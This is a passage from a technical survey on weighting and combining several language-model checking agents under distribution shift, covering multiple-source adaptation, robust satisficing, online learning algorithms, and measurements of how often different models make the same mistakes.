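w_i(x) = λ_i D_i(x) / ( λ_1 D_1(x) + … + λ_k D_k(x) ).

By Bayes' rule, agent i's weight is the probability that input x came from source i. On input a, the first agent's source has density 1 and the other's has density 0, so the first agent gets all the weight and the output is 1. On b, the second agent gets all the weight and the output is 0, so the loss is zero on both inputs. When the sources don't overlap, the rule routes each input to a single agent.

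Mansour and colleagues prove that if the proportions λ_i are known, the combined loss on the mixture is at most ε. For a convex loss, such as absolute or squared error, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses, so the combined loss on input x is at most the weighted average of the agents' losses. Averaging over the mixture then cancels the denominator in the weights, leaving the sum of the agents' losses on their own sources, each weighted by its λ_i. Each of these losses is at most ε and the λ_i add up to one, so the sum is at most ε.

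If the developer doesn't know the proportions and sets them equal, the guarantee weakens to kε. With two agents, the loss can reach 2ε − ε², or 0.19 for agents with a loss of 0.1 each. But for any fixed relation between inputs and right outputs, some choice of proportions in the formula keeps the loss at ε, or as close to it as one likes, on every possible mixture. The idea is to find proportions z that give the combination nearly the same loss on every source. Its loss is then nearly the same on every mixture, including the one with proportions z, where the previous result limits it to ε. If the developer knows nothing about the right outputs except that each agent has a loss of at most ε on its source, the best limit the researchers could prove was 3ε.

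The proof shows that suitable proportions exist but not how to find them. *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017) notes this gap and extends the theory to tasks in which the same input can have different right outputs. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) gives a practical algorithm for finding the proportions, which took seconds on a single processor for one test problem. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh had already dropped the requirement that the deployment distribution be a mixture of the sources. Their guarantee loosens as the Rényi divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions, grows.

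### Why densities are hard to estimate for text

The densities D_i are hard to use with language models. Developers rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, and several models may have been trained on much the same text. Three copies of one model with different prompts share the same training data, so the formula would give them weights that never vary with the input. A developer could instead let D_i describe the inputs on which agent i has tested well, since the theorem requires only that the agent have a low loss on those inputs. The insurer might find, for example, that one checking agent is good at medical claims and another at lost luggage claims.

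It would then need to estimate how probable each new letter is among medical claims and among luggage claims. Only the ratio of these two probabilities matters, but errors in it multiply over the length of the text. If a density model overstates the ratio by 1% per token, the error over 500 tokens is a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. Two agents that should have had equal weights would get 0.993 and 0.007.

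Working with a numerical summary of the letter avoids this, but the summary loses information. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study the resulting error in a related setting, where the density ratio is used to reweight training or test examples. They distinguish information that was never in the text, such as who wrote it, from information that was in the text but is missing from the model's representation of it. For example, two luggage claims could have nearly identical summaries even though only one mentions that the customer left the bag unattended. If either kind of missing information differs between old and new inputs and also affects the loss, the corrected estimate of performance is biased, often towards optimism.

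Lin and colleagues bound the size of this bias by a product of several factors. A developer can measure from the data how well the summary predicts the loss and how much the old and new summaries overlap, but has to assume a plausible range for how much the missing information would add to either, perhaps by checking how much the known variables add. A developer could instead train a representation in which old and new inputs look the same, but *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the representations match, the error on the old inputs is small, and the predictor still fails on the new ones.

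Mansour and colleagues tested their rule on text, using Amazon reviews from four product categories. They modelled the densities from unlabelled reviews, which caused less trouble than they had expected. However, they gave the rule the true proportions of the mixture, and product categories are easier to tell apart than, say, honest and exaggerated claims.

### Planning for the worst mix

A developer who cannot say where each agent is reliable may still be willing to assume what kind of shift will occur, such as label shift. Let L_j(w) be the average loss of weights w on inputs whose correct answer is j, and let q_j be the share of those inputs in deployment. The average loss is then

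R(w, q) = q_1 L_1(w) + … + q_K L_K(w).

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the weights that minimise the largest such loss over all mixes q within some distance of the reference mix. The developer sets this distance, called the radius. A common way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q) = q_1 ln(q_1/p_1) + … + q_K ln(q_K/p_K),

where p_j is the share of answer j in the reference data. The divergence is zero when the two mixes are equal and grows as they move apart. If the radius is too small, the real shift may fall outside it. If it is too large, the weights sacrifice performance on ordinary inputs to guard against mixes that never occur. A divergence of 0.17 also means little to most people who have to approve a claims system.

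Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a target. The developer names an average loss τ that would be acceptable on the reference mix and lets the limit on the loss rise in proportion to the shift. The fragility of a set of weights is the smallest κ for which

R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ D(q) for every mix q.

Fragility is the smallest increase in the loss limit per unit of shift that lets the limit hold under every shift considered. Cetinkaya and colleagues propose the Robust Satisficing Ensemble (RSE), which searches for the weights with the lowest fragility.

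To calculate κ for given weights, move the divergence to the other side. The condition then requires that R(w, q) − κ D(q) never exceed τ, so only the mix that makes this difference largest matters. That mix has an exact form:

q_j is proportional to p_j exp( L_j / κ ).

It is called an exponential tilt, because it starts from the reference shares and shifts them towards the answers with the highest losses. A smaller κ makes the tilt stronger. Putting this mix back into the condition gives an equation for the fragility:

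τ = κ ln( p_1 exp(L_1/κ) + … + p_K exp(L_K/κ) ).

Suppose the insurer's weights have a loss of 0.2 on covered claims and 0.8 on uncovered ones, and 90% of last year's claims were covered. The average loss is 0.26, and the insurer sets a target of 0.35. With κ = 0.2957, the expression inside the logarithm is 0.9 × 1.967 + 0.1 × 14.96 = 3.266. Its logarithm is 1.184, and multiplying that by κ gives the target of 0.35, so the fragility is about 0.296.

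| Share of uncovered claims | Divergence from last year | Average loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 0.380 | 0.395 |
| 45.8% | 0.422 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 60% | 0.751 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| 100% | 2.303 | 0.800 | 1.031 |

The limit equals the actual loss at the tilted mix, where 45.8% of claims are uncovered, and is higher everywhere else. When all claims are uncovered, the limit is well above the actual loss of 0.8. An insurer that knows both class losses could calculate the loss for any mix without the limit. Fragility is useful because it reduces the whole range of mixes to one number that an algorithm can use to compare sets of weights.

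Such comparisons make sense only at a fixed target. If the insurer raised the target to 0.5, the same weights would have a fragility of about 0.137, even though the agents had not changed. The limit would be lower for extreme shifts but higher for small ones.

### How RSE finds the weights

RSE measures loss by the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the combined probability and the truth (1 for the right answer, 0 for the others). The score ranges from 0 for complete confidence in the right answer to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong one.

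Since the combined probabilities are weighted averages of the agents' probabilities, squaring them produces products of pairs of weights. The loss on class j is therefore a quadratic function of the weights:

L_j(w) = (sum over all pairs a, b of w_a w_b A_ab) − 2 (sum over all a of w_a c_a) + 1.

Here c_a is the average probability that agent a gives to the right answer on inputs of class j. A_ab is the average overlap between agents a and b, where the overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the product of their probabilities. Suppose that, on a single claim, one agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. The overlaps are 0.82 for the first agent with itself, 0.50 for the second with itself, and 0.50 between them. With equal weights, the formula gives 0.58 − 1.40 + 1 = 0.18. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the combined probability is 0.7 and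 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

The overlaps are large when two agents favour the same wrong answer, so unlike log-odds weights, this loss accounts for shared errors. The overlaps also reduce the computation needed. With eight agents and five classes, 360 numbers summarise the whole reference sample, so the algorithm never has to return to the individual examples.

Starting from any weights, RSE computes the loss on each class, solves the equation for κ and finds the tilted mix. Cetinkaya and colleagues solve the equation using the first eight terms of a series instead of a search. The leading term is half the variance of the class losses divided by the gap between the target and the average loss, so fragility tends to be low when the agents' combined loss is about the same for every class.

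The algorithm then holds the tilted mix fixed and updates the weights. It minimises the average loss on that mix plus a penalty on the squared distance from the previous weights, while keeping the weights non-negative and their sum equal to one. Without the penalty, many sets of weights could tie for best when agents are nearly identical. The new weights change the class losses and therefore the tilted mix, so the algorithm repeats the steps until the weights barely move. If the penalty is large enough, the fragility never rises from one round to the next, and the weights approach a local minimum of the fragility. This minimum is also global because the loss is convex in the weights.

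Minimising fragility can give very different weights from minimising average loss, as a small example shows. One agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every covered claim and 0.3 on every uncovered one, while a steadier agent gives it 0.7 and 0.6. With 90% of claims covered, minimising average loss gives the first agent a weight of 0.93. The average loss is then 0.116, but the loss on uncovered claims is 0.92, and with a target of 0.2 the fragility is 0.62. Minimising fragility at the same target reduces the first agent's weight to 0.07. The average loss rises to 0.183, but the loss on uncovered claims falls to 0.35 and the fragility to 0.136.

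DRO can produce the same weights as robust satisficing. In this example, the tilted mix for the least fragile weights has 31% uncovered claims, a divergence of 0.17 from last year's mix. A developer who ran DRO with a radius of 0.17 would get the same weight of 0.07. In general, with this loss and this divergence, the robust satisficing solution for a given target is also the DRO solution for some radius. With robust satisficing, however, the developer specifies an acceptable loss instead of the size of a future shift.

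Whether that question is easier depends on how people answer it. Cetinkaya and colleagues set the target at a chosen fraction of the way from the average loss to the worst class loss, both measured for weights that minimise the average. The insurer's target of 0.35 would be a sixth of the way from 0.26 to 0.8. In their experiments, the fraction ranged from 0.19 for news headlines to 0.95 for finding a letter among filler tokens. They chose the largest values their solver could handle, to get the most protection. A target set this way reflects the solver's limits more than any judgement about what loss is acceptable.

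### What the certificate covers

Once κ is known, the developer can guarantee that the average loss is at most τ + κd for any label shift with a divergence of at most d. The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of shift.

The guarantee assumes that the claims within each class stay the same. This holds if a storm brings more valid claims of the usual kind, but not if the policy wording changes or the pipeline gets a new extraction model. The guarantee also covers other fixed groups of inputs, such as customer types or clusters of similar letters, if only the groups' shares change and the loss within each group stays the same. Every class or group must also appear in the reference data, because the divergence is infinite if one is missing. Cetinkaya and colleagues state that their tests on demographic groups and later years fall outside the proof, so the good results there are evidence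 only about those datasets. *Good Enough is Better* presents the method as a safeguard for multi-stage agent systems, but the proof covers only a single combination step.

The certificate also applies to Brier loss, and accuracy can behave differently. In the example with the steadier agent, the weights that minimise average loss get every uncovered claim wrong, because the combined probability of the right answer is only 0.32. The least fragile weights raise it to 0.58 and so get every claim right, even though their average loss on last year's mix is higher. In another example, the least fragile weights could as easily be the less accurate ones. A wrong answer has a Brier loss of at least 0.5, so the error rate can be at most twice the average loss. The limit of 0.475 in the table therefore allows an error rate of up to 95%, which is too high for the limit to give any practical assurance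 of accuracy.

Finally, the class losses are estimates. If the insurer tested its agents on 200 claims and 10% of them were uncovered, the loss on uncovered claims is estimated from 20 examples. A rare class can easily have a high estimated loss by chance, and the tilt gives the most weight to classes with high losses. The formula for the certificate does not account for this.

### Learning from feedback

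If the right answers become known soon after each decision, a developer can do without assumptions about the shift. Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, starts with equal weights and lowers an agent's weight each time it errs. After each round, the weight of agent i is proportional to

exp( −η × total loss of agent i so far ),

where the loss in each round lies between 0 and 1 and η sets the speed of learning. The system then either picks one agent at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, or averages the agents' probabilities and measures the result by a convex loss.

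Its performance is measured by regret, the system's expected total loss minus that of the best single agent in hindsight. With M agents and T rounds, the regret is at most

(ln M)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the loss from taking time to find the good agent, and the second is the loss from overreacting to single errors. Raising the learning rate η shrinks the first term but increases the second. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln M / T), which makes the regret at most √(T ln M / 2).

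For 8 agents and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.129, so each error multiplies an agent's weight by about 0.88 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. The regret is at most √(1,000 × 2.079 / 2), or about 32. If the best of the insurer's agents made 100 errors in 1,000 claims, Hedge's expected number of errors would be at most about 132. The bound is 102 extra errors over 10,000 claims, or about one per hundred, but 10 over the first 100 claims, or one in ten, so the guarantee is weak at the start.

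This bound holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary has chosen in advance. It does not contradict the impossibility results, because Hedge receives a label after every round. But the bound compares Hedge only with the best single agent, so it does not guarantee that Hedge will match the best combination of agents. If every agent becomes worse on the new claims, Hedge becomes worse too.

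Hedge can make many avoidable errors even when a shift only reverses the ranking of the agents. Suppose that agent A errs on 10% of the first 500 claims and B on 40%, and that they swap error rates for the next 500. After the first 500 claims, B has made 150 more errors than A, and its weight relative to A's is e^(−0.129 × 150), about four in a billion. B then gains on A by 0.3 errors per claim, so it needs all of the remaining 500 claims to catch up. Hedge stays with A throughout and makes about 250 errors. Each agent alone also makes 250, so the regret is near zero and the bound holds, but a system that switched from A to B at the right moment would have made only 100.

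### Fixed share for changing conditions

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth designed the fixed-share algorithm for this situation in the 1990s. After each Hedge update, every agent gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all the agents:

new w_i = (1 − α) w_i + α/M.

No weight can then fall below α/M, so an agent with a poor record can recover quickly. The regret is now measured against the best sequence of agents with at most S switches. With the best settings it is at most

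√( (T/2) × ( (S + 1) ln M + (T − 1) H(S/(T − 1)) ) ),

where H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s). The term with H is the price of not knowing when the switches will occur. For 8 agents, 1,000 rounds and one switch, the bound is about 78, so in the example the expected number of errors is at most 178, compared with about 250 for plain Hedge. The settings that give this bound are α = 0.001 and η = 0.31. With them, B would overtake A roughly 65 claims after the swap and not 500.

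The bound grows with the number of switches. With five, it reaches about 148 extra errors per 1,000 claims, which could exceed the benefit of following the best agent. The developer must also guess the number of switches in advance to set α and η, much as a user of DRO must guess a radius.

### Late and missing feedback

Insurers seldom learn the right answer immediately. If each label arrives 99 claims late, one remedy is to run 100 copies of Hedge in turn, so that each copy has its last label before it handles another claim. Each copy then handles only ten of the 1,000 claims, and the combined bound grows tenfold, from 32 extra errors to 322. Delay would do much less harm in a stable environment, where the system would merely learn later, than in a changing one, where the labels that arrive describe inputs from before the change. For example, if a storm lasts a week and appeals take three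 months, the weights adjust to the storm long after it has passed.

Missing labels do more damage when their absence depends on the decision. Suppose agent A wrongly refuses ten claims and agent B wrongly pays ten, so they are equally accurate. Five of the customers A wrongly refuses appeal and win, but nobody reports an undeserved payment. The insurer's records then show five errors for A and none for B, so Hedge moves weight to B. The regret bound still holds for the recorded errors, but it doesn't cover the actual errors, which are what matter to the insurer. If more claims followed this pattern, Hedge would move even more weight to B, although B is no more accurate than A.

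A random audit avoids this bias. Suppose experts promptly check a randomly chosen tenth of the insurer's claims, whatever the agents decided, and the insurer updates the weights only on those. The bound for 1,000 claims then rises from 32 extra errors to about 102. That is a weak guarantee for the first thousand claims, but it improves as the number of claims grows and needs no assumption about how the claims will change. If no labels arrive, Hedge keeps its starting weights, and the insurer again cannot tell the two worlds apart.

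## Measurements of how often models make the same mistake

The formulas for correlated agents require knowing how often real models fail together, which can't be derived from mathematics alone. Researchers measure it by giving many models the same questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes.

### How to measure a shared error

Simple agreement is a poor measure, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent models with accuracy 0.9 are both right on 81% of questions. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, removes this effect. Let c be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share that independent models of the same accuracies would reach. Then

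error consistency = (c − e) / (1 − e).

The result is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that fail on exactly the same questions. When the two models are equally accurate, it equals the correlation r from the theory of voting.

Error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer each model chose, although wrong votes do the most harm when they all go to the same option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore look only at questions that both models get wrong and count how often the wrong answers match. If models picked wrong options at random, their answers would match on a third of the four-option questions they both got wrong.

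Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which corrects for accuracy and also tells different mistakes apart. It keeps the formula above but redefines c as the probability that the models pick the same option when each draws its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with K options, e becomes

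e = a_1 a_2 + (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)/(K − 1),

where a_1 and a_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The first term is chance agreement on the right answer and the second is chance agreement on a wrong one.

The table compares the measures for two models that each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on the option they choose.

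| How the models fail | Error consistency | Same answer when both err | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same questions, with the same wrong option | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| On the same questions, with different wrong options | 1 | 0% | 0.32 |
| Independently, but with the same wrong option when both err | 0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| Independently, with random wrong options | 0 | 33% | 0 |

Agents can therefore have a high rate of matching errors even if they fail independently, so a developer also needs to know how often they err on the same input. CAPA also depends on the probabilities that models give each option. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly identical. Their c is 0.50, almost the same as the 0.51 for two models that choose the same answer with probabilities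 of 0.99 and 0.51.

The chance levels assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If two of the three wrong options are absurd, even unrelated models will pick the third when they err, so part of any excess over chance reflects how the questions were written. Votes concentrate on one wrong option whether the cause is the questions or similarity between the models, but a rate measured on exam questions may not apply to insurance claims.

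### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts openly available models, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that both erred gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The rate was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

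Models from different companies sometimes made nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a developer could have used both as independent checkers without realizing that the second added almost nothing.

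In a regression that held other features fixed, errors on Hugging Face matched 6.6 percentage points more often when two models came from the same developer and 7.6 points more often when they had the same base architecture. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy mattered more. The errors of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than those of two average models, compared with 5.0 points on Hugging Face. An insurer that buys its agents from three companies may therefore remove only a little of the overlap in their errors, and upgrading all three agents could reduce their total errors but increase the share they have in common.

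Goel and colleagues also report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are recorded as making the same mistake. As models improve, a larger share of their recorded mistakes comes from errors in the key.

Shared errors also distort systems in which one model judges the others, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score from that judge ranged from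 0.35 to 0.65. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, since a judge marks a right answer as wrong when its own answer is wrong.

### Newer models and open-ended answers

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models as judges choosing the better of two responses. With only two options, judges that are both wrong make the same error. On RewardBench, a collection of such pairs, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Six leading models had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes them equivalent to 1.9 independent judges by the effective-number formula.

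Pairing a leading model with an open-weight one (a model whose parameters anyone can download) gave an error correlation of only 0.07. But the open-weight judges were less accurate, and unequal accuracy limits how high the correlation can be. For two models with accuracies of 0.89 and 0.70, for example, it cannot exceed 0.54. The pattern also varied with the inputs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of paired responses, the leading models lost most of their advantage in accuracy, and the Gemini judges shared errors about as much as the open-weight judges did (correlations of 0.32 and 0.29).

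All these tasks offer a short list of answers. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers a task without one, in which models recommend software packages and sometimes name packages that don't exist. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 had 104 invented names in common. This count is not a rate of shared error, because the names came from nearly 200,000 responses and a name could be counted even if each model produced it rarely. But tempting answer options cannot explain the overlap, because the models could have invented a practically unlimited number of names.

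### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured both shared errors and their effect on a vote. The study tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option questions. Accuracy averaged 74.6%, ranging from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

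The 87% may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, models choosing among the wrong options at random would score 67% on questions that two models fail and 63% on questions that three fail. A question that only one model fails would count as 100%.

An equal-weight vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. Independent models with the same accuracies would have scored at least 98%, so shared errors, rather than the presence of weak models, can explain the shortfall. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a developer who didn't know which model was best would have done better to use the vote than to pick a model at random. A developer with good test data could have used Gemini alone, which answered 19 more questions correctly than the vote.

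At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of four-option questions, so this oracle accuracy does not support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers. They tested only the majority vote, not a weighted vote or one that discounts near-duplicates, so the evidence also does not support their conclusion that no unsupervised rule can recover the answers.

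The researchers also found that models grouped more by strength than by developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they based the groups on simple agreement, which is higher for accurate models even when errors are independent. If errors were independent, Opus would still agree with Gemini on 79% of questions and with Sonnet on 71%. A measure that corrects for accuracy, such as CAPA, would show whether any grouping remained.

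Some of the shared errors came from flaws in the test. Of the ten hardest questions, two asked about a resolution that the prompt did not include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The vote missed 48 questions, so such flaws would explain most of its errors only if they were much more common.

### Families that outvote the rest

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, but five were from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so that family had five votes. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Across three datasets, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, by a measure based on the main patterns in the correlations.

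In Bugaud's first remedy, the models within each family vote, and then the families vote, with log-odds weights at both steps. On the 2.5% of VQAv2 questions that the best model got right and the ordinary weighted vote got wrong, the family vote was right 26% of the time. On the 48% of questions where the best model and the majority were both right but some model was wrong, the family vote lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 90.2%. Overall, it scored 86.6%, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary weighted vote.

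A milder correction did better, raising accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on all three datasets. It multiplies each model's weight by the accuracy of its family's best member and divides it by the family's size to the power 0.4. Setting aside differences in accuracy, a family of five counts as about 2.6 models. A method that learned from labelled examples when to prefer a minority answer gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. A simple correction for families can therefore add little accuracy even when models share many errors.

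The family pattern was stable across the datasets. The gap between within-family and between-family correlation was 0.13 on VQAv2, 0.14 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and 0.15 on GQA, which tests reasoning about how objects relate. Accuracy was less stable. A model tuned on VQAv2 scored 84.8% there and 67.2% on TextVQA, while a closely related model scored 83.6% and 82.9%. A discount for family membership might therefore work better than a weight based on past accuracy when the inputs change. Bugaud did not test this, because the weights for each dataset came from that dataset's own correct answers.

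### When every agent reads the same evidence

Agents can also share errors because an earlier stage gave them the same material. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions, first without help and then with a report on each question. A retrieval system compiled the reports, and every model received the same ones.

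The report increased the average share of models that were right from 74% to 81%, and the median share of models giving the most popular answer from 85% to 97%. Even so, the number of questions on which the most popular answer was right fell from 153 to 149. That fall is small enough to be chance, since even four changes for the worse and none for the better would occur by luck about one time in eight.

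This is probably because the report mainly helped weaker models with questions that the majority could already answer. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54% to 76%, while that of DeepSeek-R1, the best model without the report, fell from 88% to 84%. The share of questions that nearly all the models answered correctly increased, but the share that few answered correctly also increased, from 9% to 11%. On one question, the share of models that were right fell by 79 percentage points.

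Without the report, the vote got 153 answers right and the best single model, DeepSeek-R1, got 148. With the report, the vote got 149 and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 154. Neither comparison is exact, because picking the best of 34 models after seeing the results favors the single model, but together they suggest that shared evidence can remove much of the benefit of voting. The experiment does not isolate the effect of sharing, because no condition gave the models different reports of equal quality. The insurer could test for this effect by running the retrieval stage separately for each checking agent and seeing whether the vote improved.

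### Unanimous verdicts on medical claims

Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg tested how reliable models are when they agree. Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* summarises the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. Ten models labelled 108 health claims as true, false or disputed, in Russian and English. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims but contradicted the medical experts on 31% of those. A vote of the three was right 67.6% of the time, about as often as one stable model.

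If the vote covered all 108 claims, it was right on 73 (67.6%). It was right on 62 of the 90 claims on which the models agreed (69%), and so on 11 of the other 18 (61%). Unanimous votes were therefore only slightly more accurate than the rest. Three independent models, each 67.6% accurate and with errors spread evenly over the two wrong labels, would agree on only 32% of claims and be right on 97% of those.

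In 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts, the models called a claim disputed when the experts had labelled it true or false, according to Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*. The models chose "disputed" almost 60% of the time, although only 26% of the claims had that label. When they answered true or false, they were right 87–96% of the time. Some of the wrong "disputed" verdicts may be due to wording. One claim was that rosehip infusion raises blood sugar. The experts labelled it false, but the models called it disputed because people may drink the infusion with sugar or honey.

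When all the agents give the same verdict, no set of positive weights can change it. A developer who knew that only about a quarter of claims were disputed could instead use Bayes' rule to make every agent less likely to choose the label "disputed".

### Whether errors become more alike on unfamiliar inputs

Measurements on one set of questions show that agreement between agents is weaker evidence than it would be if the agents were independent. The insurer cannot learn from them whether its agents' errors will become more alike when the claims change. For that, it would need to compare the agents' errors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, correcting for accuracy.

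Suppose two agents err on 10% of familiar claims and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 on each kind. Both agents fail on 4.6% of the familiar claims and 25.6% of the unfamiliar ones, a more than fivefold difference even though the correlation is the same. If the insurer pooled equal numbers of both kinds, it would measure a correlation of 0.47, higher than on either kind.

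In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 154 questions whose outcomes might have been in the training data. The difference is within sampling error, so this imperfect comparison gives no sign that errors were more alike on outcomes the models had not seen.

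The level of 0.77 also needs careful interpretation, because forecasters can share an error without sharing a misjudgement. If two forecasters correctly give every event a probability of 70%, their errors will be identical because the outcomes are the same for both. A question with an unseen outcome may still be of a familiar kind, such as another election, so this comparison covers only a mild form of unfamiliarity.

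The Colombian benchmark includes one question that depends on a 2024 court ruling, which Manrique and colleagues believe the models had not seen in training. Only one of the 15 models answered it correctly. A single question is weak evidence, but researchers could directly compare CAPA on familiar and unfamiliar law by using a larger set of questions, matched for subject and format, about rulings from before and after each model's training.

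## Experiments that fit weights on one kind of input and test them on another

The calculations with three checking agents do not show whether the agents with the best records tend to be the ones that fail when the inputs change. Researchers can find out by fitting weights on one set of questions and testing them on another set whose answers they also know.

### Film reviews and questions with a changed mix

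Cetinkaya and colleagues tested RSE, their method for finding the least fragile weights, on eight openly available models with roughly 4 to 24 billion parameters. Their datasets included SST-5, which contains film reviews, and TREC, which contains questions to be classified by the type of answer they need, such as a person, a place or a number. They fitted the weights on 80% of the items and used another 10% to find the class that the models got wrong most often. They then drew test sets from the last 10%, with this class making up a growing share. They repeated the procedure with 20 random splits.

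The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on the original mix and on a test set that contains only the hardest class.

| Weights | SST-5, original mix | SST-5, hardest class | TREC, original mix | TREC, hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 52.1 | 25.1 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| Proportional to accuracy | 52.7 | 24.5 | 77.7 | 62.1 |
| Lowest average loss | 52.9 | 28.3 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Distributionally robust | 50.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
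| RSE | 48.0 | 36.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 |

The weights with the lowest average loss, which take no precautions against a shift, beat equal weights at every level of shift on both datasets. Their lead grew as the mix of inputs changed, from 0.8 to 3.2 percentage points on SST-5 and from 0.9 to 5.4 on TREC. Equal weights won in the three-agent example because two steady agents could outvote the one that failed, but here most of the models failed together. On the hardest class of SST-5, six of the eight scored below 30%, so an equal-weight average had no steady majority to rely on. An equal-weight vote did about as badly as the average (25.3% on SST-5 and 60.8% on TREC).

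Weights proportional to accuracy helped little because they were nearly equal. When calculated from accuracies on the original SST-5 mix, they ranged only from 0.10 to 0.14, while equal weights would each be 0.125. The benefit of fitting weights therefore depends on the method used to fit them.

On the original mixes, RSE's protection against shifts left it less accurate than the weights with the lowest average loss, by 4.9 points on SST-5 and 0.9 points on TREC. It overtook those weights only after hardest-class reviews had replaced about two fifths of the SST-5 mix, or after about 15% of the TREC mix had changed. For a developer who expects either no shift or the most extreme one, RSE gives higher expected accuracy only if they put the chance of the extreme shift above 38% on SST-5 or 16% on TREC. The paper's claim that RSE consistently outperforms its rivals holds only for the larger shifts.

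These shifts also suit RSE, which guards specifically against label shift. Even then, 36.3% is poor for a task with five possible answers, where random guessing would score 20%.

### How much of the gain comes from a looser target

The comparison included KL-RS, an earlier method that also minimises fragility. Its target was an average loss only 10% above the lowest achievable, whereas RSE's target on SST-5 lay 70% of the way from the average loss to the loss on the worst class. KL-RS scored 52.8% on the original mix and 28.8% on the hardest class, almost the same as the weights that minimise average loss. RSE's looser target probably accounts for much of its advantage, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

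Cetinkaya and colleagues found similar evidence in a second experiment, which varied RSE's target on SST-5 from 0.65 to 0.94. Under the most severe shift, RSE outperformed the distributionally robust weights only when the target exceeded about 0.75, and it did best near 0.9. Accuracy on the original mix fell as the target rose. The rival methods kept the settings from their original papers or software throughout, so tuning them for severe shifts might narrow the gap.

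GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did nearly as well on SST-5 by itself as RSE did. It scored 48.8% on the original mix and 35.2% on the hardest class, and it stayed within 1.1 points of RSE at every level in between. Averaged over all the levels, RSE scored 40.3% and GPT-oss-20B 39.9%. But a developer would have had little reason to choose GPT-oss-20B, since it ranked only fifth of the eight models on the original mix. Mistral-Small-24B, which ranked first there, fell to 26.9%. RSE found a reliable combination from reference data alone because it uses the loss on each class as well as the average.

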